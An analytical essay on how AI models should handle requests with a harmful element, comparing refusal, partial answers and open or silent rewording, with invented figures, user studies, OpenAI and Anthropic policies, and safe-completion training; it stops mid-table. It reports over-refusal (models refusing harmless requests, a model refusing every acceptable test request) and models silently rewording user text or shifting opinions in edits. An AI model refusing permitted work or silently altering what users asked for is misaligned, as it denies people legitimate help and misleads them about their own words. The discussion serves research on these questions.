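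When the answers are uncertain, the model's default reply matters. In *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, the government had to prove that the alternative wouldn't work, partly because governments can punish speakers and may want to silence dissent. A model that declines to write a letter has no such power, so the presumption against refusing should be weaker. That presumption still makes sense for ordinary insults and falsehoods, where a wrong guess does limited damage. For weapons that could kill many people, the presumption should favor refusal, and a developer should have good evidence that an alternative is safe before its model uses it.

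### Ranking the replies in three cases

The table ranks four replies from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Warnings don't get a column of their own, because they remove nothing.

| Case | Open rewording | Partial answer | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, landlord letter | 1. She gets a letter she can send | 2. She gets a list of points and has to write the letter | 3. She writes the letter herself, perhaps with the slur | 4. The landlord reads an insult that does nothing for the complaint |
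| B, campaign post | 1. He gets the whole argument about the road | 2. He gets an outline | 3. He writes the post himself, perhaps with the bribe | 4. Residents read a lie about a named official |
| C, thriller | 1, provided that the build is really vague | 2, or 1 if the model can't keep the build vague | 3. He loses the scene, and nobody gets the instructions | 4. Anyone who buys the book gets working instructions |

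The ranking of compliance in case A is the least certain. Only the landlord will read the letter, and a tenant who writes badly may suffer more from having no letter than the neighbour would from one word he never sees. One could reasonably rank compliance above refusal there, but their order makes little practical difference because open rewording is better than both.

A refusal that offers an alternative ranks above a bare refusal in all three cases, but only slightly if the offer is poor. A novelist who needs the bomb scene gains little from an offer to write a different one. An offer is more useful when it specifies what the model would accept. If the model replies, "I can write this scene if the build stays vague," the novelist needs only one more message to get what an open rewording would have given him at once.

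Silent rewording has no fixed place in the table. Measured by the amount of text delivered, it is a mild restriction, since it provides as much as open rewording and far more than a refusal. But it also changes the user's words without her knowledge, which a refusal does not. Suppose a man with poor eyesight dictates a letter of complaint to a hospital and calls the surgeon a butcher. If the model writes "the surgeon" throughout without telling him, he sends a calmer letter than he intended. If it had refused, he could have asked his daughter to type the letter.

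The replies therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from permissive to restrictive. A user who wants a usable text quickly may prefer the silent change, while one who cares about speaking in his own words may prefer the refusal. The harm from not mentioning the change also depends on whether the user would notice it. The tenant will probably see that a short letter lacks the word she asked for. The novelist can't tell working instructions from plausible nonsense, so he may assure his publisher that every step is accurate. A one-sentence note under the text removes this problem for both of them.

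### A numerical comparison

Ranking the replies in a single conversation assumes the user's intent is known. A developer has to choose one policy for many users, some of whom are lying. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the choice depends on them.

Suppose 1,000 people send a request like the one in case C, 980 with a legitimate aim and 20 who want to hurt somebody. A model that always refuses prevents all 20 harms but serves nobody. A model that always uses open rewording gives 90% of the legitimate users (882 people) a scene that works for them and prevents 19 of the harms.

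| Policy | Legitimate users served | Harms prevented | Harms let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Open rewording | 882 | 19 | 1 |
| Comply | 980 | 0 | 20 |

Compared with refusing, open rewording serves 882 more people and allows one more harm. Refusal is the better policy only if that one harm outweighs the value of serving those 882 people. This is very implausible if the harm is an insult in a letter, but quite plausible if it is a serious injury, since a novelist who doesn't get a scene has lost perhaps an hour's work.

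Compared with open rewording, complying would serve another 98 people but let through 19 more harms. By the same method, open rewording is therefore better than complying if one harm outweighs more than about five served requests. With these figures, it is the best of the three policies if one harm is worth between about five and 882 served requests.

Suppose the harm is catastrophic. The 1,000 people ask a chemistry question whose answer could help someone make a poison that kills a crowd. The model can't separate the dangerous steps well enough to reword the answer, so it must either refuse or give a partial answer in general terms. The partial answer is useful to 686 of the 980 legitimate users (70%), but 4 of the 20 ill-meaning users learn enough from it to succeed. Refusal is better if one poisoning outweighs about 172 useful partial answers, because 686 divided by 4 is 171.5. Almost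 anyone would accept that a mass poisoning is worse than 172 legitimate users having to look elsewhere. Refusal would still be better if only one ill-meaning user succeeded, when a single poisoning would have to outweigh all 686 useful answers.

The share of ill-meaning users matters as much as the quality of the replies. If half of the 1,000 users were ill-meaning, and the model served and failed at the same rates as in the thriller example, open rewording would serve 450 people and let 25 harms through. Refusal would then be better if one harm outweighed just 18 served requests. This is one reason to treat case E more strictly than case C, since a request with a harmful core probably comes from a group with many more ill-meaning people.

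The calculation is crude. It counts every served user equally, although one may be a professional novelist on a deadline and another somebody passing the time. It also credits a refusal with preventing all 20 harms, when some of those people would find the information elsewhere, and it assumes refused users get nothing, when many would manage without the model. It should count only the difference the model makes. In case A, using total harms and total letters would overstate both the harm and the benefit, because the tenant can write the letter and the slur on her own.

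Not everyone accepts that small benefits to many people can outweigh a terrible harm to one. On T. M. Scanlon's view, as Howard describes it, we should compare the strongest reason any individual has on each side instead of adding the reasons together. A person whom the poison would kill then has a stronger claim than any student, however many students there are. When the harm is grave, someone who holds this view will therefore refuse sooner than someone who adds up benefits and harms. When the harm is an insult, the two methods will usually lead to the same decision, because a tenant's interest in getting some sleep is stronger than whatever the neighbour would gain from a refusal over a rewording.

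### How users react to refusals and partial answers

The example treats every user as either served or not, but people also care how a model turns them down. Zheng and colleagues measured this by having 480 participants each use four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions, acting out an innocent motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. Some participants got full answers to the innocent questions and some form of refusal to the malicious ones, and the rest got the reverse. Participants rated each reply immediately on scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

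Full answers scored about 5.4 for helpfulness, 5.5 for satisfaction, 5.4 for transparency and 2.3 for frustration. The table shows how much the scores for the other replies differed from these.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
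| Redirection to related information | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

A direct refusal lowered helpfulness ratings to about 1.7, close to the bottom of the scale. Explaining the refusal made it seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful, as one would expect, since a tenant who knows why the model refused still has no letter. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier research, including a 2024 study by Joel Wester and others, which found refusals without reasons especially frustrating. An explanation is worth giving because it takes little effort, but it doesn't make a refusal less restrictive.

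The transparency ratings are a reason to be careful with the other ratings. Participants rated partial compliance, which gave a vague answer without saying so, as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons. They were evidently judging how open the reply seemed, and they could not know what it had left out. A developer that trained a model on such ratings could reward concealment.

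Participants' assigned motives made surprisingly little difference. They rated partial compliance about 2.5 points more helpful than direct refusal when playing innocent users, and about 2 points more helpful when playing malicious ones. The type of reply also explained about 22% of the variation in their judgements of what was ethically appropriate, while the motive explained less than 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues infer that models' behaviour shapes people's views of how models should behave. That may be right, but getting the answer they asked for may also have put participants in a better mood and made their judgements more generous.

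The study's choice of questions is its biggest limitation for a comparison with the tenant or the novelist. Participants asked questions, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are, that were deliberately chosen to be harmless in themselves and suspicious only because of the motive. Refusing to answer such a question looks absurd, which may be why refusals scored so badly. A novelist who asks for a working bomb, by contrast, has some idea why a model might refuse. The study also did not test open rewording. I would guess that the note lowers satisfaction a little and is well worth including.

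Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants saw only single exchanges and may not have stayed in their assigned roles. A real novelist with a chapter due could be much angrier about a refusal than someone paid to imagine being one, or could rephrase the request and soon forget the refusal.

### When refusal is the better reply

Severe harm is the most obvious reason to refuse, as the poison example shows. This reason is strongest when the harm is irreversible. An official can sue over a false accusation, and a publisher can correct it in the next edition, but nobody can take back a recipe once a poisoner has read it.

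Another reason to refuse is that a model may be unable to identify which part of an answer is dangerous. It might explain the general principle of a reaction and withhold the temperatures to stop a poisoner, but a particular poisoner may already know the temperatures and need the principle. A partial answer is safe only if no likely reader can complete it, and the model has very little information about its readers. The slur in case A doesn't raise this difficulty because the harmful word is obvious.

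Repeated attempts make partial answers riskier still. In the poison example, 4 of the 20 malicious users succeeded. If each of them tried three times, with the same independent chance of success each time, about half would succeed. Refusal would then be better if one success outweighed only about 70 partial answers. People can also combine pieces from different conversations. The note that makes an open rewording honest may even help them by showing which part the model treated as dangerous.

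Persistent users can get past refusals too. In the example, the refusing model never gave in, but a fair comparison would have to test both policies against the same determined users. Refusal still has an advantage even if it sometimes fails, because a successful refusal gives away none of the information that a successful partial answer would.

Developers already keep their strictest rules for the most serious subjects, as OpenAI does with bombs. OpenAI's rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb, so a scene that mentions a bomb but gives no usable instructions complies with it as fully as a refusal does. If tests show that supposedly vague scenes often contain real steps, a developer may still want its model to refuse somewhat more than the rule requires. This is the reverse of the margin that Howard describes for speech laws, since it accepts some wrongly refused requests in order to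 avoid a disaster.

A developer could also pass a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If the weaker model can't explain how to make the poison, it can answer the student's general questions without much danger of giving the method away. This would work only for harms that need expert knowledge. Even a very weak model can produce slurs or make up a bribe, so this approach would be useless in cases A and B. The student would also get worse answers to her harmless questions, and might blame the subject or herself unless she knew a different model was replying.

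A model that justifiably refuses one request can still help with others. If it won't write a novelist's bomb scene, it can edit the chapter before it and discuss how the hero finds out about the bombing plot. Refusing everything else in the conversation would deny the novelist help without making anybody safer, unless the later requests were attempts to get bomb-making instructions in pieces.

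## Telling the user what was changed

The tenant in case A asked for a slur, so a model that leaves it out departs from her instructions and has a change to report. If she had asked only for a firm letter, the model would have nothing to report, because every draft contains choices the user didn't make and nobody expects a list of them. Similarly, the novelist in case C asked for bomb-building steps that work, so a vague build departs from his instructions. If he had asked only for a tense scene with a bomb in it, a vague build would be one way of writing the scene.

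A model should tell the user when it departs from something she specified or would take for granted, such as the completeness of a translation. It should also change only what it must to avoid the harm, because telling her about one changed word doesn't justify five other edits.

### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public instructions to its models, contains an example very close to case A. A user wants a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, "Someone fun and active. No white people." The approved reply is an open rewording, in which the model explains that it can't include racial exclusions because they would be discriminatory, and then supplies the finished ad. In a companion example, the user wants "No parents", and the model should write the ad as requested.

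In other examples, the model doesn't reword the request. When a user asks for a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the model in the approved reply declines and offers to draft a letter that isn't aimed at one person. The user has to ask again to get it. When another user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline and suggest legitimate ways to chase the claim. Refusing makes sense there because no part of a forgery is harmless. The letter about the mayor is closer to the roommate ad, and the model could have written an untargeted version immediately. Perhaps OpenAI thinks an untargeted letter is no longer what the user wanted.

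Anthropic's constitution treats this question mainly as one of honesty. Claude may help with part of a task or suggest a safer route to the user's goal, but it shouldn't do something different from the request unless the user asks it to. It has to be open about declining. Handing over a weaker result while pretending it is the full one counts as dishonesty.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
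| May the model help with part of a task? | Yes, as in the roommate ad | Yes |
| May it substitute something the user didn't ask for? | Yes, in several approved replies | Not unless the user asks |
| May it pass off weaker work as full effort? | Presumably not, under a section headed "Do not lie" | No |
| Must it give reasons? | Yes for omissions that local law requires, not for every refusal | No, but it must make clear that it is declining |

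Google's guidelines for its Gemini app mainly list kinds of output to avoid, so they give less guidance on what to tell users when Gemini drops part of their request.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on whether a model should substitute safer content for what the user requested. When a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, OpenAI wants the model to decline and then describe how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. When a user asks for a pamphlet recruiting for ISIS, OpenAI wants the model to outline how such pamphlets work and how families can counter them. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could offer either of these but shouldn't write it unless the user asks.

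Both rules seem to allow a model to drop the slur from the tenant's letter, since it then does part of the task. They may differ when a model replaces what it removed with something new. For example, it might remove the invented bribe from the volunteer's post in case B and add a paragraph about traffic noise, which he never mentioned. Under Anthropic's rule, the model would suggest the paragraph and let him decide. That seems the better rule for political writing, because the volunteer will have to defend the new argument in public as his own.

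OpenAI's disclosure rules are strictest for omissions that local law requires. If a law makes a model leave out more than OpenAI's own rules do, the omission must be "transparently indicated to the user in each model response", along with the type of information removed and the reason. For limits that OpenAI sets itself, the general instructions are less clear, so a model has to rely more on the examples. A model should typically ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher rule, and if it can't fulfil an instruction, it should say so explicitly and follow the rest. Taken literally, "ignore" could allow a model to drop the slur without telling the user, although the roommate example suggests otherwise. It would be simpler to extend the rule about legal omissions to every omission, since the tenant needs to know what is missing regardless of who prohibited it.

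These provisions come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised twice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 revision dealt with false premises and teenagers' interactions with the model, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the rules on omissions, though both revisions included small edits that OpenAI didn't itemise.

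### Text the user has already written

OpenAI makes an exception for text that the user supplies. A model should generally translate, summarise or correct such text even if it would refuse to write it from scratch. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content and gains little that is dangerous. If the tenant pastes in her letter and asks for help with the grammar, this exception appears to let the model leave the slur in.

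The reasoning fits case A almost as well, because there too the tenant supplied the word herself. The cases differ in how much the model contributes to the insult, since composing a sentence around a slur contributes more than correcting the commas near it. They also differ in what the user expects. Someone who asks for proofreading will probably check the punctuation and trust that the words are still hers, so she is more likely to miss a silent deletion there than in a new draft.

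The exception doesn't allow a model to complete or correct dangerous instructions. Suppose the novelist pastes in a scene with real bomb-making steps, one of them wrong, and asks for a full edit. The model shouldn't correct the wrong step or tell him "I left the mistake in step four," because that would show him where the error is. It can still be honest by telling him that it edited the language and didn't check any technical details.

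### The case against silent rewording

If a model returns the altered letter with only the words "Here is the letter," it has stated nothing false, but it lets the tenant believe the letter was written as requested. One more sentence saying what was changed would prevent this.

Silent rewording can also commit users to things they didn't mean. Suppose a patient has emails proving that a clinic manager lied about a waiting list. She asks for a complaint that says so, but the model writes that the manager "was mistaken". She signs it, and the manager's lawyer later points out that she called it a mistake. Fisher's idea that a user makes a text her own by adopting it doesn't justify this edit, because the patient didn't know what she was adopting.

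Not telling users what was changed also protects the developer's rule from criticism. OpenAI links publishing its rules to a wish for AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". A published rule helps only if users can tell when a model has applied it to them. In case D, the novelist will complain if the model refuses to write the racist's dialogue. But if it softens the dialogue without telling him, he may think the model writes dull dialogue. The developer then hears no complaints and may conclude that its rule works well.

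### Where silence does no harm

A notice can sound like a lecture, it interrupts the work, and users who see one under every reply will stop reading them. These are good reasons to keep notices rare and short, and some exchanges don't need one.

Suppose a customer-service agent is using a model to write an email and types, "Tell this idiot his refund is coming on Friday." The word "idiot" is part of the agent's instruction to the model, and he doesn't expect to see it in the email. A model that leaves it out has followed the request, so it has nothing to disclose. The same is true if a user asks for a professional tone and the model drops a swear word from her notes, because her instruction authorised the change.

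Deciding whether to tell the user is harder when the correction might embarrass them. Suppose a man writing a wedding toast uses an outdated word for the bride's ethnicity, apparently without knowing that it offends people. Silently replacing it would spare him the correction, but he might still say the old word at the wedding if he departs from his script. A friend would tell him kindly and in private, and a model can easily do the same.

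A user can also agree to silent changes in advance. If the tenant tells the model to clean up her language from now on without mentioning it, she knows what kind of text she is getting. This resolves most of the complaint about friction. Such consent covers tone and manners better than substance, since agreeing to the removal of a few swear words doesn't extend to the removal of an accusation.

In the remaining cases, a model can consider whether the user would want to know about the change before sending the text. Anthropic sets a stricter standard, telling Claude to avoid even white lies. The two standards conflict less often than one might expect, because leaving out something the user never wanted doesn't create a false belief.

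### Rewritten image prompts

OpenAI has already tried changing requests on a large scale, with the image generator DALL-E 3, which it released in 2023. A language model rewrote users' requests before the generator received them. It added detail to improve the pictures and enforced OpenAI's policies, for example by removing the names of public figures and specifying traits of people whom the user had left undescribed. Developers who built on DALL-E 3 couldn't switch the rewriting off, but OpenAI sent them the new wording along with each image. Their own customers saw the new wording only if the developer showed it to them.

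In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into GPT-4o, and relaxed its restrictions on depicting adult public figures. It continued to use rewriting, and when a language model revises an image request in OpenAI's later developer tools, the developer can still retrieve the revised version.

Google's dispute was much more public. In February 2024, users asked Gemini for pictures of historical people and received, among other things, racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. That month Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring pictures of people in August 2024 with a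 newer generator, Imagen 3, initially for paying users. It did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable individuals or images of children. Raghavan attributed the fault to tuning, so it is less clear how much hidden rewriting of prompts contributed.

Most of these requests contained nothing harmful, so they are an imperfect precedent for the tenant's letter, but they do show the difference between filling a gap and overriding an instruction. A system that varies a doctor's appearance is filling in a detail the user left open, while one that varies the appearance of a German soldier in 1943 is contradicting a request that largely settled it. Gemini's users caught the error because they knew roughly what such soldiers looked like and could post the pictures online. Someone reading a softened letter of complaint has no similar way to tell that it was changed.

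Showing users the altered prompt would have helped them see what had happened and perhaps remove the added words. But the soldiers would still have been inaccurate, so a model needs to make the right change as well as tell the user about it.

### Edited posts on contested topics

Models can also change a text even when no rule requires it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from five families write social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, atheism and nuclear energy. In one task the models turned a person's argument into a post, and in the other they improved an existing Twitter post. The researchers explicitly told the models to preserve the original voice and meaning.

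Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing it with posts that people had already labelled by stance. An edit's bias is the new score minus the old one. The improvement task used up to 200 posts on each side of a topic. The main analysis counted only edits that kept a post on its original side, since few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

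Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, still shifted the opinions in posts significantly on all six topics in the improvement task. It pushed them towards "in favor" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models behaved similarly, though in a few cases a model showed no significant shift on a topic. A significant shift is one that is unlikely to be chance, but it can still be too small for the person who wrote the post to notice.

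There is fairly good evidence that the classifiers' scores track opinion and not just the clarity of the writing. If clearer writing made every opinion look stronger, it should push supporters' scores up and opponents' scores down, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found an overall push in one direction. When they gave the models ideological viewpoints to adopt, the scores also moved as one would predict. For instance, the bias in favor of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. The scores are still a machine's estimate of what a reader would take from the post.

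A model's stated opinions only partly predicted bias in its edits, with a correlation of 0.41. The models expressed positive views of atheism when asked directly, but still tended to edit posts against it. A developer therefore can't rule out biased edits by asking a model for its opinions.

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied how small shifts could affect a social network by adapting a standard model of how opinions spread. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of the opinion she started with and the opinions in the posts she reads. The AI edits those posts, pulling each one slightly towards a fixed point of its own. The researchers compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who never changes his mind.

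Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their starting opinion a weight of 20% and the posts they read 80%. The AI's fixed point is 0.7, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards it, so the first edits turn 0.5 into 0.52. People read those posts and move a little, the AI edits their next posts, and the process repeats. If *x* is the opinion at which everyone settles, then

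*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.7)

which gives *x* ≈ 0.557. Opinions have risen by 0.057, almost three times the shift from one edit. If people instead give their starting opinion a weight of 80%, they settle at about 0.505, and the total movement is smaller than a single edit. The amplification therefore depends heavily on how easily people change their minds. My example also assumes that the AI edits every post, an assumption that the researchers relaxed in simulations on data from real networks.

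The experiment tested polishing, and the researchers discarded the few outputs in which a model refused because of offensive content, so it doesn't show how far opinions move when a model removes an insult. But rewording includes polishing, and a model that drops the slur from a post about immigration may also soften the argument. The notice would then mention the slur but not the larger change, perhaps because the model hasn't detected it. For text that the user wrote, software can solve this by comparing the two versions and marking every difference. A new draft has no earlier version to compare it with, which is another reason to keep the rewording close to the harmful element.

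The same researchers also show why outsiders need to see a developer's instructions. They examined a feature on X that has the chatbot Grok explain other people's posts. Grok was more likely to supply context that agreed with a post if the post opposed abortion than if it supported abortion rights. Because X had released the feature's implementation, the researchers could trace the imbalance to one specific guideline, which a user reading a single explanation could hardly have done.

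### Reasons that sound like accusations

An honest notice can still insult the user. Li and colleagues collected refusals from 16 models, which gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, in 70% of them. The models gave no reason in 23%, cited their own rules in 6%, and claimed to lack the ability in 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

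A reply can give an ethical reason without reproaching the user. OpenAI's roommate reply, which explains that a racial exclusion would be discriminatory, would probably count as ethical under this scheme. Li and colleagues separately record whether a reply presents the request or the user's intent as wrong, which they call a negative stance. Naming a category of content that the model won't write doesn't count as one. They found judgmental wording across topics. It was least common in refusals about suicide and self-harm, where users may already feel ashamed, but it still appeared in about 40% of them.

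Sympathy can go wrong in a similar way. When somebody asked how to paralyse a person with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern can be as judgemental as open criticism. A model that left out the tenant's slur and added that she seemed to be struggling with anger would make the same mistake over a much smaller matter.

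OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. This decline matters less when a model rewords a request instead of refusing it, since a tenant who gets her letter doesn't also need an apology.

Some of the labels are more reliable than others. The model's labels matched those of human coders 91% of the time on negative stance, but only 81% of the time on whether a reply presented its alternative as morally better than the request. A second model identified only 6 of the 20 replies that people had labelled as doing this. The study also covers only wording, so it can't show that users feel judged. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues measured users' reactions, but it compared kinds of refusal, not kinder and harsher ways of giving the same reason.

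### Writing the notice

A good notice states in one sentence what the model left out and why, without describing the user's character, and then gives the user a way to object.

| Case | Poor notice | Good notice |
|---|---|---|
| A, landlord letter | "I removed your racist language. Everyone deserves respect." | "I left out the word for your neighbour because I don't write ethnic slurs about people. If anything else now sounds too mild, tell me and I'll make it firmer." |
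| B, campaign post | "I can't help you spread disinformation, so I've corrected your post." | "I left out the bribe because you told me it was made up. If I misunderstood and there is a published source, please send it." |
| C, thriller | "I've kept the build impressionistic, which makes the scene more suspenseful." | "I kept the build vague for safety, so the steps wouldn't work. If a moment feels false, I can rework it without adding usable detail." |

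The poor notice in case A describes the edit accurately, but most of it is about the tenant. In case B, the volunteer can't tell from "corrected" which claim was removed, so he would have to search the post to find out. The poor notice in case C is the most polite of the three and the least honest, because it presents a safety decision as a literary one.

An easily missed, milder version of that fault is to give a true reason that isn't the actual reason for the change. In the earlier example, the model told the tenant it had left the word out because "the complaint doesn't need it." That was true, but the model removed the word because it was a slur. A good notice tells her so, so that she can dispute the actual reason.

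If the model invites the user to object, the objection must be able to change something. In case B, a source could change the model's answer, so it makes sense to ask for one. In case C, the working steps aren't open to discussion, but the novelist can still object to the writing. If he objects to the rule itself, he needs a way to reach the developer, such as a feedback button, because the model can't change the rule for him.

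The model doesn't ask users to explain themselves in any of the good notices. OpenAI tells its models never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, and this rule would also discourage asking the tenant whether she really plans to send her letter. Inviting the user to correct a misunderstanding mostly avoids this problem, because a user who was quoting someone can say so, but nobody has to reply before using the letter.

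The notice should go outside the draft so that the user doesn't accidentally send it to the landlord. It should refer to "the word for your neighbour" without repeating the word itself. If the product inserts drafts directly into an email and leaves no room for a comment, the developer has to show the notice elsewhere, such as in a margin note or a message that appears before the user presses send.

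## Training models to give the safe part of an answer

Refusal training doesn't teach a model to write the tenant's letter with the harmful part left out. Developers sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then reward the model for answering the acceptable ones in full and declining the rest. Since there is no label for a mixed request like the tenant's, the model learns to write either the whole letter or none of it. IEEE Spectrum quotes Alex Beutel, who leads safety research at OpenAI, as saying that the company used to approach such decisions "as a binary".

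*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how badly refusal training can handle a question about fireworks. A user asked what current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance would reliably set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, and how likely it was to misfire. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered in full and added a list of components. But when a message asking for the same figures began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused.

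At least one of these replies must be wrong, because the figures are equally dangerous in both. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, points out that somebody might want such information for a Fourth of July display, a school project or a bomb. A model that sorts requests has to guess the user's purpose, and o3 apparently guessed from the phrasing.

### Earlier methods

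Crowdworkers who compared replies from Anthropic's early assistants rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions. As a result, the assistants often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable message could make them evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive.

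"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a two-stage training method. In the first stage, researchers gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful, then told it to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this several times and trained a model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices helped determine the reward.

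In one example of the rewriting step, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model's first answer recommends an app, and the rewritten answer says that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The rewritten answer is a refusal with an explanation, which is appropriate for a request with a harmful core. By "non-evasive", Bai and colleagues meant that the assistant should explain its objections, and they didn't train it to look for a part of the request that it could still fulfil.

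*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes work at OpenAI on the style of refusals. The researchers assigned each kind of request one of three ideal responses: a short "hard" refusal, a more sympathetic "soft" refusal for subjects such as self-harm, or compliance. A language model then checked each reply for simple features, such as an apology or a judgemental remark. The researchers added a weighted sum of the results to the reward for general helpfulness.

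The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings alone refused every acceptable request in their test, because the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals. After they corrected the data, the model produced nothing unsafe in their own evaluation but wrongly refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The model trained with rules avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and wrongly refused only 3% of acceptable requests.

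This is a large reduction in over-refusal, but the method still classifies requests before it scores replies. In a simplified version of the rules that Mu and colleagues give, any reply that "complies" with a hard-refusal request is unacceptable, even if it answers only part of the request. If a developer put the tenant's request in that class, a polite letter without the slur would rank below a refusal that insulted her.

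### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. It builds on the method used for o1 and o3, which taught models to reason about a written safety policy before answering. The first stage uses supervised examples, meaning prompts paired with the reasoning and answers that the model should learn to produce:

1. Trainers take a prompt from a safety category, such as illicit behaviour or hate, and add the policy for that category.
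2. A reasoning model consults the policy, works out what to say and writes an answer.
3. Another model, which can also see the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. Trainers remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

Under the earlier method, the reasoning model had to choose between complying and refusing. It can now answer a harmless question directly, give general guidance when the policy restricts the details, or decline with a brief reason and a constructive alternative when no part of the answer is safe to give. The general guidance is what this report calls a partial answer, though OpenAI calls it a safe completion too.

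OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the reply would make wrongdoing materially easier. For example, a model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. The user's intent still matters when he states it clearly. If he says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

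In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates how safe each reply is, and another rates how helpful it is. The reward for reply *i* is

*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully follows the policy gets *s* = 1, a severe or definite violation gets *s* = 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets something in between.

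The following invented scores show how this works for the fireworks question, assuming that the policy prohibits the exact figures:

| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance, with all the figures | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer that explains firing circuits in general terms and says it withholds the figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

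The partial answer gets six times as much reward as the refusal, and full compliance gets none. Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation. If it added them, full compliance would get 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

### Credit for a safer alternative

Redirecting the user can also earn a high reward, because the helpfulness score, *h*, counts both direct help, which is doing what the user asked, and indirect help, which is serving the user's wellbeing or underlying goals. A reply can help indirectly by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting something relevant and safe, so a model that can't safely answer can still earn more reward by doing this than by only apologising.

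GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question withheld the figures and explained that they could enable harmful use. It referred the user to safety standards, a licensed technician and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. If this reply scored 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward would be 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the bare refusal.

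Yuan and colleagues describe the reply as high-level guidance. It is closer to a refusal with an alternative than to a partial answer, since it offers only the template and explains none of the calculations. The template would be useful to somebody organising a licensed display, but a student with a physics exercise would learn almost nothing from it. The reward also encourages a model to substitute something the user didn't request, which Anthropic's rules restrict.

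The formula allows a model to trade a little safety for more helpfulness. Suppose the partial answer revealed slightly more than the policy allows, which raised its helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9. Its reward would rise from 0.6 to 0.72. With these helpfulness scores, the more revealing answer gets a higher reward whenever its safety score is above 0.75. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for strict adherence to the policy, but the formula achieves this only if the safety scorer penalises small violations heavily enough.

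The same reward would favour rewording in case A. A letter without the slur is almost as helpful as the one the tenant requested and much safer, so it should earn more than a refusal. But the formula doesn't distinguish open rewording from silent rewording. The helpfulness scorer gives credit for a transparent refusal, but a letter that silently omits the slur isn't a refusal and might score just as well as one with a note about the change. A developer that wants the note would have to make sure the scoring rewards it.

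### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled comparison, both models resembled o4-mini and differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. The production comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models also differ in general ability, design and training data, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method.

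The researchers used about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and collected four replies per prompt from each model. A reasoning model judged whether each reply was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts by apparent intent. "Dual-use" here means the user's intent is unclear and the information could be used for good or ill.

| Apparent intent | Controlled comparison: effect of safe-completion training | Production comparison: GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
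|---|---|---|
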